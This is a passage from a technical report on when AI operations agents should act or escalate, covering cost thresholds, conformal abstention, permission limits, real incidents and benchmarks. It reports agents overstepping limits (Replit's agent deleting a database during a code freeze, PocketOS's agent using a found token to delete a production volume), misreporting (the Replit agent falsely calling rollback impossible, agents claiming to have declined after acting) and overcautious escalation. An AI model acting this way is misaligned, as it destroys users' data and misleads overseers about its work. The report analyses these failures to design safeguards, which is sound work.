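Here are two invented examples, with gains and losses in minutes of lost service:

- *Restarting a pod* (one running copy of a service in Kubernetes). A right restart saves 10 minutes and a wrong one costs 5, so the threshold is 5 / 15, or one third.
- *Failing over a database.* A right failover saves 30 minutes. A wrong one costs 3,000, because engineers may have to reconcile two conflicting copies of the orders. The threshold is 3,000 / 3,030, or 99%.

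An agent that is 80% sure should therefore restart the pod without asking and leave the database alone. The restart is worth trying even when it probably won't work.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove an equivalent rule. They also prove that a consistent bias in the agent's confidence, in either direction, raises the expected loss. The size of the increase depends on the action. If the agent overstates its confidence by five percentage points, in the worst case it restarts a pod at a true probability of 28% instead of 33% and loses 0.75 minutes on average. The same bias can lead it to fail over the database at 94% instead of 99%, which loses about 150 minutes on average.

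### Delay and further checks

B includes the time a person would take to respond, so the threshold changes with the time of day. If the engineer needs 300 minutes on a Sunday night instead of 30, B rises to 300 and the threshold for the failover falls from 99% to 91%. This assumes a wrong failover does the same damage at any hour. If the damage also grows tenfold while nobody is watching, the threshold stays at 99%.

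The agent can also look for more evidence before it decides. Suppose it is 90% sure that the failover is right and can run a check that takes two minutes. The check passes 95% of right diagnoses, but its value depends mainly on how often it passes wrong ones:

- If it passes 1% of them, the agent is 99.9% sure after a pass and can act. Checking first gains 0.9 × 0.95 × 30 − 0.1 × 0.01 × 3,000 − 2, or about 21 minutes on average.
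- If it passes 10% of them, the agent is 98.8% sure after a pass. That is still below 99%, so it has to escalate whatever the result, and the check has wasted two minutes.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies this idea to LLM judges. When the judge is uncertain, the system tries a second mode of evaluation before it abstains. It accepted more verdicts than a system with only one mode, and the error rate among accepted verdicts stayed within the chosen limit in every test.

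### Whether models follow the rule themselves

The easiest way to apply the rule would be to state the costs in the prompt and let the model decide. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on predicting outcomes such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. The prompt gave the accuracy of a simple statistical method on similar cases. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate.

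For each model, the researchers estimated the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B it was above 100%, so that model would usually escalate even if its answer were certain to be right. Larger models did not consistently escalate more or less readily than smaller ones. A company that replaces one model with another may therefore change its escalation policy without noticing.

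The researchers then penalized a wrong answer four times as heavily as escalating, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%. GPT-5-mini made the right choice in 64.7% of cases without the penalties in its prompt, 75.8% with them, and 87.1% when it also reasoned for longer. A small Qwen model fine-tuned on worked penalty calculations scored almost 100%. But when the researchers removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, its score fell to about 84%, because it made up a figure and calculated from that. It seems safer to do the calculation in ordinary code, using a probability from the agent's past record.

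Agents with tools also have trouble knowing when to abstain. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests them on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should complete one task in each pair and decline the other, which differs in a single detail, such as a missing parameter, a failed tool or two conflicting records. On average, 17 models available by May 2026 correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should complete and 59.1% of those they should decline. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Conflicting evidence, the category most like diagnosing an outage, was the hardest, with an average score of 28%.

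The models were no more careful when a mistake would change something. They abstained correctly in 58.5% of tasks that involved an action and 61.8% of tasks that asked only for a report. In tasks where the warning sign appeared only during the work, a tool had already returned that sign before 74% of the failures, so better evidence would not have prevented most of them.

In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have abstained, it took the action and then claimed to have declined. Seven models cancelled a flight before they pointed out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. An operator who reads only the agent's final message would miss this, so checking for abstention requires the log of tool calls.

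### A consistency test for actions

Hammar and colleagues move the decision out of the model. In their 2026 system for recovering from cyberattacks, the model proposes actions and a formula decides whether to accept one:

1. The model reads the logs, a description of the network and the list of actions so far. It proposes several candidates for the next action (three in the experiments).
2. For each candidate, the same model predicts how many more actions the recovery would need afterwards.
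3. Software calculates how closely these predictions agree.
4. If the agreement is above a threshold, the system picks the candidate with the shortest predicted recovery.
5. If not, the system abstains and collects feedback on the action it would have picked. The feedback can come from an expert, a database lookup or a trial in a *digital twin*, which is a virtual copy of the network.
6. The system adds the feedback to the prompt and returns to step 1.

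If T₁ to T_N are the predictions and T̄ is their average, the agreement is

λ = exp(−β × [(T₁ − T̄)² + … + (T_N − T̄)²] / N).

It equals 1 when all the predictions match and approaches 0 as they spread out. The constant β sets how fast it falls. The team set both β and the threshold to 0.9.

Suppose the three predictions are 5, 5 and 6:

- The average is 5.33.
- The squared distances from it are 0.11, 0.11 and 0.44, which average 0.22.
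- The agreement is exp(−0.9 × 0.22) = 0.82.

Since 0.82 is below 0.9, the system abstains. This test is strict enough that three whole-number predictions pass only if they are identical. The paper's example of similar predictions (10, 12 and 11) scores 0.55.

The formula compares only the predicted times and ignores the actions themselves. Suppose the shop's agent proposes rolling back the deploy, failing over db-3 and restarting checkout. If it correctly predicts that these would leave one, two and two actions, the agreement is again 0.82, and the system abstains even though the model proposed the right action and ranked it first. If all three proposals are instead to fail over db-3, each with one predicted remaining action, the agreement is 1 and the system accepts the failover. Like semantic entropy, the test can miss a mistake that the model makes every time.

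### The conformal guarantee

The system needs some principled way to set the threshold. The team used *conformal abstention*, which sets it from examples of known mistakes:

1. Collect n sets of candidates from which the system would have picked a hallucinated action. The team prompted the model with example incidents and checked the actions by hand to get 100 such sets.
2. Calculate the agreement for each set and sort the results from lowest to highest.
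3. Choose κ, the largest share of hallucinated choices that may get through. Multiply n + 1 by 1 − κ and round up. The score at that position in the list becomes the threshold.

With 100 sets and κ = 5%, the calculation is 101 × 0.95 = 95.95, so the threshold is the 96th score.

If the next hallucinated choice comes from the same distribution as the examples, its score is equally likely to land in any of 101 places in the order. Only five of those places are above the 96th score, so the system has a 5/101 chance of accepting it, just under 5%.

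The method works with any measure of agreement or confidence, though a poor measure will also block many good actions. The number of examples limits how strict the method can be. With 100 examples, it can't guarantee a share below 1 in 101, and if the operator sets a lower limit, the system always abstains. The method also assumes that future incidents resemble the examples, which may not hold after a big change to the software.

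This guarantee is easy to misread. It limits the share of hallucinated choices that get through, but an operator usually wants to know what share of the executed actions are hallucinated. That also depends on how often the model is wrong and how many good choices pass. Suppose 5% of bad choices and 60% of good ones pass. Out of 100 choices:

| | If a fifth are bad | If four fifths are bad |
|---|---|---|
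| Bad actions executed | 20 × 0.05 = 1 | 80 × 0.05 = 4 |
| Good actions executed | 80 × 0.60 = 48 | 20 × 0.60 = 12 |
| Share of executed actions that are bad | 1 / 49 = 2% | 4 / 16 = 25% |

The 5% guarantee holds in both columns. A new kind of outage that the model mostly gets wrong could move the shop from the first column to the second, and the threshold would not show the change. *ProbeID* (2026), which describes a method for checking the identity of agents' tools, has a similar guarantee. It warns that a rule that rarely reaches a decision can have a much higher error rate among the decisions it does reach.

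### Limiting errors among executed actions

Other methods limit the error rate among accepted answers directly, but they need a lot of data. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) tests several possible cut-offs on cases with known answers. It certifies a cut-off only if the accepted cases contain so few errors that luck is an unlikely explanation. With ten cut-offs and 90% certainty overall, certifying an error rate of at most 30% takes at least 13 accepted cases, and a rate of at most 10% takes at least 44, even if none of those cases is wrong.

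The database failover needs an error rate below 1%. By the same formula, certifying this would take 459 accepted cases without a mistake, since 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01. Few companies have close to that many failovers on record, so most can't get this kind of certificate for the actions that need it most. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) also identifies conditions under which one well-known family of these methods provably can't certify a model's output.

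*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) deals with a model that keeps learning after deployment, so that old cases stop being representative. In its example, a hospital's contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check. The software keeps a running score for each possible cut-off, starting at 1. With the 5% limit, each released answer that passes multiplies the score by at most about 1.003. At the setting that gives this maximum, a failure multiplies the score by about 0.947, so one failure cancels about 20 passes. The software uses a cut-off only when its score is high enough to be strong evidence that the error rate is within the limit.

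The researchers' method was the only one of ten they tested that kept to its limit and still released answers in every setting. It depends on a reliable automatic check. An operations team can use monitoring to see whether the alerts stopped after an action, but a restart that only hides a fault for an hour would pass that check.

### Results on 25 incidents

Hammar and colleagues tested their system on logs from 25 incidents in four public datasets of cyberattacks. A recovery was complete when it had met six conditions, such as containing the attack, preserving evidence and restoring services. The system ran on a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, which the team fine-tuned for this work. It needed an average of 12.02 actions per recovery, compared with 16.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the three much larger models tested.

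The system with abstention had a 0.02 probability of taking a hallucinated action, compared with 0.06 for the same system without abstention. It requested feedback 2.24 times on average, and an average of 1.13 of those requests were unnecessary.

Abstention cut hallucinated actions by two thirds, which is useful, but a guarantee that only 5% of hallucinated choices get through would suggest removing nearly all of them. The gap may exist because the test incidents differed from the calibration examples, or because each retry added feedback to the prompt, which may have changed how the model's mistakes scored.

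The comparison with other models needs caution. The datasets recorded the attacks but contained no recovery plans, so the researchers wrote the reference plans themselves, following standard procedures, and judged every model against them. They published the plans, so others can check them. The feedback in the tests was also unusually good because it explained in words why an action would or would not work, whereas a digital twin might show only that the timeouts continued.

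### The 2025 method

An earlier system without abstention already had most of the lead over Gemini. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) tested that system on the same four datasets. It took 13.46 actions per recovery, compared with the same 16.21 for Gemini. Fine-tuning mattered most, since without it the figure rose to 25.68.

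That system also generates several candidates. For each one, the model simulates the rest of the recovery, and the system picks the candidate with the shortest simulated recovery. It always picks one, even if all of them are bad.

According to the paper's bound on hallucination, the system will pick a good candidate if there is at least one and the model's predictions are accurate enough. The remaining risk is that every candidate is hallucinated. If each has an independent chance h of being hallucinated, this happens with probability hᴺ for N candidates. With h = 0.4, that is 6.4% for three candidates and about 1% for five.

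In the experiments, hallucinations fell much more slowly than this as the number of candidates grew, along a roughly straight line. The researchers attribute the gap to running only three simulations per candidate, which made the estimates too rough. The accuracy condition is also extremely demanding:

δ > 2η × J × (J′ + 1)

Here δ is the least time that a good action saves, and J and J′ are the longest actual and predicted recoveries. η is the total difference between the predicted and true probabilities of what happens next, on a scale from 0 to 2. If a good action always saves one step and no recovery takes more than six, η has to be below 1 / 84, or about 0.012. Probably no current model predicts the course of an outage that well. The formula hᴺ also treats the candidates' mistakes as independent, although one model often repeats the same mistake.

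The conformal guarantee is therefore an improvement, because it holds even if the model's predictions are inaccurate, provided there are representative examples of its mistakes. The tradeoff is that the system sometimes declines to act.

### Tiered thresholds

An agent can do more than act or hand over. It can act and notify someone, or propose an action and wait for approval. Cherifi (2026), in *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management*, describes a system that diagnoses and repairs charging stations with five tiers:

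| Confidence | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | Acts and records the action in a log |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | Acts and notifies an operator |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | Recommends an action and waits up to four hours for approval |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | Hands over with everything it has found |
| Below 0.50 | Calls for a human expert |

Some actions are off limits at any confidence, including switching high-voltage contacts and changing emergency stops.

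In a controlled test on 18,000 labelled incidents, the system resolved 78% without a person and had a false-positive rate of 3.8%. It handed over half of the unresolved incidents because its confidence was too low, and another 28% needed new hardware. Cherifi, who founded the company that develops the system, carried out the evaluation alone, and none of the results come from stations in public use.

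In the study, the tiers depended heavily on calibration. With uncalibrated confidence scores, diagnostic accuracy barely changed (87.1% instead of 87.6%), but the share of incidents resolved without a person fell to 42.8% because most of the raw scores were below the cut-off for acting.

Under the cost rule, a single tier cut-off of 0.90 is right only for actions where a mistake does nine times as much harm as a success does good. It is too cautious for restarting a pod and far too lax for failing over a database. The list of forbidden actions covers the most dangerous cases, but all other actions share the same cut-offs. The system also lowers its confidence score when an action affects safety. This makes it more careful, but the score then combines the chance of being right with the harm of being wrong, so nobody can read it as a probability. It would be cleaner to keep the probability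 separate and give each type of action its own threshold.

### When abstention returns the work to people

A cautious agent may not save much work. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju note that an agent that always escalates does not reduce the human workload. Hammar and colleagues (2025) reject having an operator check every action for hallucination because this "defeats the purpose" of using a model, yet they also recommend human validation before execution in most cases.

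The earlier example shows the size of the burden. When a fifth of choices are bad, the filter passes 49 out of 100 and blocks 51. In 32 of those 51 cases the agent had the right action, so if every blocked case goes to an engineer, most of the interruptions are needless. Whether they are worth it depends on the action. The table gives the total gain in minutes over 100 decisions, with an invented rollback (B = 20, H = 200) added to the two earlier actions:

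| Action | Always act | Act only if the filter passes | Always escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pod restart | 700 | 475 | 0 |
| Rollback | −2,400 | 760 | 0 |
| Database failover | −57,600 | −1,560 | 0 |

For the restart, the objection is right, and the agent should act without the filter. For the failover, the filter is not strict enough, because 2% of the actions it lets through are wrong and the limit is 1%. The filter is the best choice only for the rollback. With these pass rates, it is worth using when the harm from a mistake is between about 1.7 and 48 times the benefit of a success.

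Abstaining also takes less work when a digital twin or another query can handle some of the blocked cases before they reach a person. When a person does have to take over, the agent can pass on the evidence it has gathered, as Amazon's Kiro agent did. Escalating then takes less work, which lowers B and raises the threshold for acting alone.

The other way to reduce hand-overs is to make mistakes less harmful. If the shop could undo a wrong failover and lose 30 minutes in total instead of 3,000, the threshold would fall from 99% to 50%, and an agent that was 80% sure could go ahead.

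## Limiting what the agent may do

Supporters of the fourth answer assume that any agent will sometimes be confident and wrong, so they build protection into the systems around it. In April 2026, an agent deleted the database of Crane's company. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, he argues that rules in a prompt are only advice, because nothing forces a model to follow them. He wants limits built into access tokens and the software that receives the agent's commands.

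Applied to the shop's agent and its planned failover of orders-db, the usual limits are:

- *Read-only access by default.* The agent can query logs and metrics but can't change anything.
- *Narrow credentials.* A credential is the password or token that a program presents to gain access. The agent's credential could let it roll back checkout but not touch orders-db.
- *Separate environments.* Engineers test changes on a copy of the shop, called *staging*. An agent working there has no access to the live shop, called *production*.
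- *Dry runs.* The agent has to rehearse the failover before carrying it out.
- *Reversible steps.* The old machine keeps its data until someone confirms that the new one works.
- *Separate backups.* The agent has no credential that can delete them.
- *Approval.* An engineer has to agree to the failover first.

None of these would find the real cause, so the timeouts would continue, but the shop would probably keep its orders.

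The five cases below involve agents that were writing code or managing files. None was responding to an outage, but an on-call agent with similar permissions could run the same commands.

### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. He asked it to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. According to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), the command to create the subfolder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked.

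The agent then moved the files one at a time. If the destination folder doesn't exist, the Windows move command renames the file instead. If an agent moves a.txt and then b.txt to a missing folder called "new", a.txt becomes a file named "new", and b.txt takes the same name and overwrites it. Gupta was left with only the last file and never got the others back.

Listing the folders after the first command would have exposed the failure. A reader commenting under Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data* suggests an even simpler safeguard, adding a backslash after the folder name so that the move command returns an error when the folder is missing.

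Gupta asked the agent to undo the damage, and it searched for his files in the folder that had never existed. Vanlightly concludes in *Remediation* that an agent that misunderstands a system may be the wrong one to repair it, and that the means of recovery should be outside its control.

### Replit and the "impossible" rollback

In the same month, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. According to Slashdot, it still deleted his production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Hackaday (2025) identifies the command as a database push, which changes a database to match the program's code.

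Nobody has established what the agent had wrong before it ran the command. Its false statement afterwards is much better documented. It told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. LatestLY reproduces his later post, which reports that the rollback worked. The Stack quotes what appears to be Replit's own documentation, according to which a rollback includes database changes. If Lemkin had trusted the agent, he would have given up on data that he could recover. (Hackaday wrongly reported that everything was lost.)

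The agent could delete production data while working in development because no barrier separated the two environments. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded that the company had begun to separate them automatically. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he also promised a mode in which the agent can only plan.

### DataTalks.Club and the wrong state file

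*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (Grigorev, 2026) is the fullest first-hand account. Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online, and was using Claude Code to manage his servers through Terraform. Terraform keeps a list of the resources it manages, called a *state file*, and uses it to determine what exists.

1. On February 26, 2026, Grigorev started work on a new laptop that didn't have the state file. Terraform had no record of his existing servers and began to create new ones.
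2. He stopped it and told Claude to delete only the duplicates.
3. He copied the old state file from his previous computer so that Claude could compare the two sets. Claude replaced the current state file with the old one, and he didn't notice.
4. Claude announced that it would run "terraform destroy", which deletes everything in the state file. It explained that this was cleaner, since Terraform had created the duplicates.

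The false belief was that the file still listed only duplicates. It listed the real course platform, so the command deleted the platform's database, network and load balancers. It also deleted the automatic snapshots, leaving Grigorev with no copy he could see of two and a half years of students' work. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows.

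Grigorev had not turned on deletion protection, and he had no backups independent of Terraform. Claude had earlier advised him to keep his new project apart from the course platform. He overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

### PocketOS and the borrowed token

Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software for car rental firms. On April 24, 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging when it found that two credentials didn't match. By Crane's account, it decided to fix this by deleting a *volume*, the storage attached to an application, at the hosting company Railway. It found a token in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single "volumeDelete" request. Nine seconds later, the production database and the backups Railway kept in the same volume had been deleted.

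The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payments, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the rest, according to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether the token could have been restricted. Crane says he created it to manage web domains, that nothing warned him it could delete volumes, and that Railway's tokens can't be restricted. Abdelwahab says Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, and that this one had the broadest access available. He concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make it obvious which kind to pick. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude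 wiped a startup's database* says the agent "was allowed to operate with production-level access". That is misleading if it means somebody gave the agent the token for this work, because both Crane and Railway say the agent found it.

Railway seems to be right that a narrower token existed, and one limited to staging would have stopped the deletion. But Crane also has a point, because apart from a login system for other companies' apps, the options Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works but not what it can do there. A token for managing production domains might still have been able to delete production data.

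The other missing barrier was a delay before deletion became permanent. Railway kept volumes for 48 hours if they were deleted through its dashboard, but erased them at once if they were deleted through its programming interface. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explains this difference to another customer, who lost a volume on April 13. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

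### Claude Opus 5 and the scratch database

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records a case from July 28, 2026, based on one developer's post and two write-ups of it. Claude Opus 5 was using the tool Prisma to repair the structure of a personal project's database. It ran "prisma migrate diff", which compares two versions of a database's structure and can use a *shadow database*, a scratch copy that Prisma can wipe. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables. The developer, who had granted the agent access to production, later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

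A list of safe commands might well have included this one, because "diff" sounds like something that only reads.

### Confessions

After an agent causes damage, users often ask it why. Replit's agent replied that it had panicked when its queries came back empty. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. Although Crane presents this as the agent "on the record", it is text generated after the deletion, and The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises caution for that reason.

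When asked to explain its actions, the model works from the transcript, which contains the commands and their results, so it can report what it ran, often faster than a person could find it. A plausible motive is much harder to check. One commenter in a frontpage discussion of the Gemini case suggests a simple test in which someone gives a model an invented transcript and asks why it took those actions, and the model will give reasons for things it never did.

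An agent's confession can also be inaccurate. According to Gemini's apology, its commands had sent Gupta's files to an unknown location, but the files had actually overwritten one another. The command log is better evidence, and it is enough to show which barrier was missing.

### Invention and other failures

| Case | Agent's error | Disobeyed an instruction | More access than the task needed |
|---|---|---|---|
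| Gemini CLI | Treated a failed command as a success | No | No |
| Replit | Called a working rollback impossible | Yes | Yes |
| DataTalks.Club | Used the wrong state file | Yes, apparently by mistake | Yes |
| PocketOS | Apparently assumed the volume served only staging | Yes, by Crane's account | Yes |
| Opus 5 | Gave the live database as the scratch one | None reported | Yes |

The agent clearly invented something in only the first two cases: a folder in one and a technical limit in the other. Replit's invention came after the deletion, so it can't have been the cause. In the other three cases, the agent acted on a real resource without checking what it was. A check that the target exists would catch the shop's "db-3", but it would have allowed the action in all three of these cases.

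More of the cases in the table involve an agent with too much access than an agent that invented something. That is partly a selection effect, since an agent without access to anything valuable rarely makes the news. It still suggests that a company can prevent much of the damage by limiting access, even if it doesn't know why its agent goes wrong. The Gemini case is the exception, because an agent can't move files without permission to do so, and only a check or a backup would have helped.

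### How products separate investigation from repair

Companies differ in how much they let an agent do. Microsoft's database agent only reads telemetry, while Devin Oncall may finish a repair before it pages anyone. Railway's own agent falls in between. Abdelwahab says it can diagnose a failed deployment and propose a code fix, but leaves destructive operations for the user to review. Other companies' agents can connect through a separate Railway server, which uses short-lived tokens and limits them to the projects the user chooses. These agents can still use a permitted tool on the wrong service, so Abdelwahab goes too far when he claims that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue".

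These divisions work only if the agent can't go around them. In April, Railway had a review step and a delay, but the PocketOS agent bypassed both by calling the API directly.

Amazon had a similar gap in December 2025. According to a Financial Times report summarised by The Decoder, engineers let the coding tool Kiro change a live system, it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026) explains that Kiro normally needs two people to sign off its changes. In this case it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than intended.

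Amazon disputes the report. It says that the cause was a misconfigured role and "not AI", and that the interruption affected one cost-reporting service in one region. The same thing could have happened, it argues, with any tool or a manual action. This is a fair point about the permissions, but it doesn't explain who or what chose to delete the environment. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to production. (The Kiro team's on-call triage agent is a different system.)

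### When approval becomes routine

A person who has to approve every step soon stops reading the requests. If an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 1,000 is destructive, the person will see a destructive request only about once every 20 days.

Fortune (2026) reports that some programmers let agents act without asking because it saves time. The Daily WTF, which is critical of Crane, points out that Cursor asks for approval before it uses another company's tools, unless the user has put the tool on a list of exceptions. People add tools to the list and go a long time without problems.

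Expertise doesn't solve this either. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* notes that Grigorev teaches Terraform in his courses. He saw Claude announce the destroy command, thought it sounded logical and let it run.

These anecdotes don't measure how often people approve a harmful command, but they suggest two improvements. The first is to ask for approval less often. In the Kiro team's triage agent, 96.9% of tool calls only read data, so if only the rest needed approval, reviewers would be asked about 31 times in 1,000 calls. The second is to show the reviewer a dry run instead of the agent's explanation. Grigorev read a sensible argument for deleting duplicates, whereas a dry run would have listed his course database among the things Terraform was about to delete.

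Grigorev now reads every plan and runs the commands himself. Crane wants a confirmation step that an agent can't complete, such as one sent to the owner by text message.

### The right command on the wrong target

Approval and narrow permissions both rely on a command doing what it appears to do. In *[Windows] Agent Shell*, a Cursor user reports that an agent tried to delete one temporary folder. Windows misread a backslash next to a quotation mark, and the command ran across the whole drive, making about 210,000 deletions in 40 seconds. The agent concluded only that the clean-up had failed, although the error messages listed folders from all over the drive.

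*Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive* describes a similar case, in which an agent trying to remove an empty folder deleted about 200 gigabytes and the user had to reinstall Windows. Slashdot's *Google's Vibe Coding Platform Deletes Entire Drive* reports that a Google Antigravity user lost a drive when the agent tried to clear a project's cache.

In the two Cursor cases the agent had chosen a reasonable target, and an engineer asked to approve "delete the temporary folder" would have agreed. Running the agent under an account that can't write anywhere else protects better than asking for approval. Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, describes a case where Claude Code began deleting from the top of a Linux system. The operating system refused thousands of deletions in system folders because the agent's account didn't own the files, but it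 didn't protect files the account did own.

### Waiting and undoing

Approval also makes users wait longer during an outage. When Li and colleagues gave their agent playbooks, it resolved recurring faults in a median of 282 seconds. If an engineer had needed ten minutes to approve each repair, the total would have been about three times as long. The delay could be much longer at night.

The usual compromise is to let the agent take reversible steps immediately and make it wait for approval before taking any others. This is safe only if the steps can actually be undone, so somebody has to test that. Grigorev's snapshots were gone when he needed them. Every night, his software now builds a new database from the latest backup, runs a simple query on it and keeps it ready as a replacement.

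A 48-hour delay before deletion protects the data but does not keep the service online. PocketOS would still have gone offline, though undoing the deletion could have restored it in minutes instead of days. Some actions cannot be undone, and Vanlightly gives the example of an email that the wrong person has already read.

Other actions become harder to reverse with time. If the shop fails over orders-db and decides to switch back a minute later, it has a few new orders to copy back. After a day, the new machine holds a day's orders that db-2 lacks, and simply switching back would lose them.

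## Whether stronger models remove the problem

Permissions, delays and approvals all slow an agent down. Much of that cost would be unnecessary if newer models simply stopped making things up.

### The case for waiting

Newer models already hallucinate less in some tasks. Terraform rejected a much smaller share of newer models' files in a study by Vargas and colleagues than of GPT-4o's files in a study by Nekrasov and colleagues, although the two studies used different tasks and checks.

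A better model also helps when the agent stays the same. On *SREGym*, the agent Stratus diagnosed 40.4% of faults with the model Kimi K2.5 and 61.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Lu and colleagues saw a smaller gain when they replaced Qwen with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A better model would often have evidence to use. In 69 of 70 incidents that Gopal and Krishnan examined, the faulty component had at least one abnormal metric. That metric may not have been enough to identify the fault, but few of these failures came from a complete lack of data.

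Stronger models may do better with less guidance. Gopal and Krishnan gave GPT-5.2 a five-step procedure, one step of which favoured the component with the earliest anomaly. The model solved 11 of 78 incidents with the procedure and 22 without it. Deleting only the earliest-anomaly rule raised the number solved to 19 and cut the median error in the fault's start time from 700 seconds to 34. The data often began with the after-effects of a previous fault, so the earliest anomaly could point to the wrong component. After allowing for the number of comparisons, these differences could still be due to chance, but they fit Rachleff and colleagues' argument that machinery built for older models now hinders newer ones.

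Package names are a counterexample. The best model that Churilov tested in 2026 invented them about as often as the best model of 2024.

### OpenRCA since January 2025

The longest record of progress comes from Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025), a benchmark of 335 failures in three companies' systems with 68 gigabytes of telemetry. Gopal and Krishnan write that the agent gets a half-hour window and has to report one or more of the faulty component, the reason for the failure, and the start time to within a minute. It scores only if everything requested is right.

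| Reported | Model | Setup | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | GPT-4o | Original agent | 9.0% |
| January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Original agent | 11.3% |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not specified | 34.9% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.2 | Original agent | 11.4% to 29.4%, depending on the system |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.2 | New agent with learned rules, one system | 42.3% |

The figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, comes from LLM Stats' *OpenRCA*, a leaderboard that lists no other model. That figure is three times the best score from January 2025. With the original agent, GPT-5.2 solved about 22% of all the incidents, roughly twice as many as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

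The setup matters as much as the model. For the last result in the table, Gopal and Krishnan had a model study one deployment of an online marketplace, gave it the correct answers, and had it write rules for telling the faults apart. On a second deployment, these rules raised GPT-5.2's score from 14.1% to 35.9%, and removing the five-step procedure raised it further to 42.3%. The score was only 19.2% with rules that the model wrote from just the names of the faults and metrics. Similarly, RCAFlow, a system tested with the older model DeepSeek-V3, solved 34% to 47% of incidents with a file of troubleshooting rules and 10% to 16% without it.

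This suggests that the models lacked, among other things, information about how one company's system fails. A stronger model can't have learned that in training if the company never published it.

*EviRCA* criticises OpenRCA's original agent as costly and unstable, so the benchmark may also understate what models can do. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) point out in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* that a single overall score shows neither which systems a lead holds on nor how the score came about. Still, *DataTrace* (November 2026) reports that even strong models solve well under half of the incidents. Gopal and Krishnan also cite a study by Kim and colleagues, who ran five models on the whole benchmark and found that the main kinds of failure persisted in stronger models.

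A newer test shows faster progress. ITBench-AA covers the work of reliability engineers, and models lose points for naming components beyond the true cause. In May 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a top score of 47%, for Claude Opus 4.7. In its later ranking, GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. GPT-6 Astra is newer than GPT-5.6 Sol but is not in the top three, and it took the fewest turns of any model, 12.9 per task. Taking more turns does not guarantee a higher score, however. In May, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 83 turns and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 and scored about 46%.

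### Live faults in SREGym

An OpenRCA agent searches a fixed set of files, so it can't test a repair. *SREGym* instead gives agents a running Kubernetes system with simulated customers. In each of its 90 problems, software breaks something in the system, for example by setting a wrong port or corrupting part of a disk. The noisy version adds temporary, unrelated disturbances, such as a pod that crashes and recovers by itself.

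The agent submits a written diagnosis and then tries to repair the system. An LLM judge that knows the cause answers nine yes-or-no questions about the diagnosis, in three groups:

- Does it name the component where the fault began, and not one that the fault merely affected?
- Does it describe the fault correctly, with details such as the wrong port number?
- Does it get the extent of the damage right?

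Each group counts for a third of the score. A diagnosis needs at least 7/9 to pass, so one that fails every question in any group cannot pass. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 diagnoses. Ordinary code checks the repair by testing whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy again.

| Agent and model | Right diagnosis, quiet → noisy | Successful repair, quiet → noisy | Both, quiet → noisy |
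|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% → 62.6% | 75.6% → 76.3% | 60.7% → 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% → 59.3% | 63.7% → 61.9% | 53.3% → 45.9% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% → 51.5% | 78.5% → 61.1% | 54.8% → 39.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% → 38.1% | 40.4% → 41.9% | 27.4% → 26.7% |

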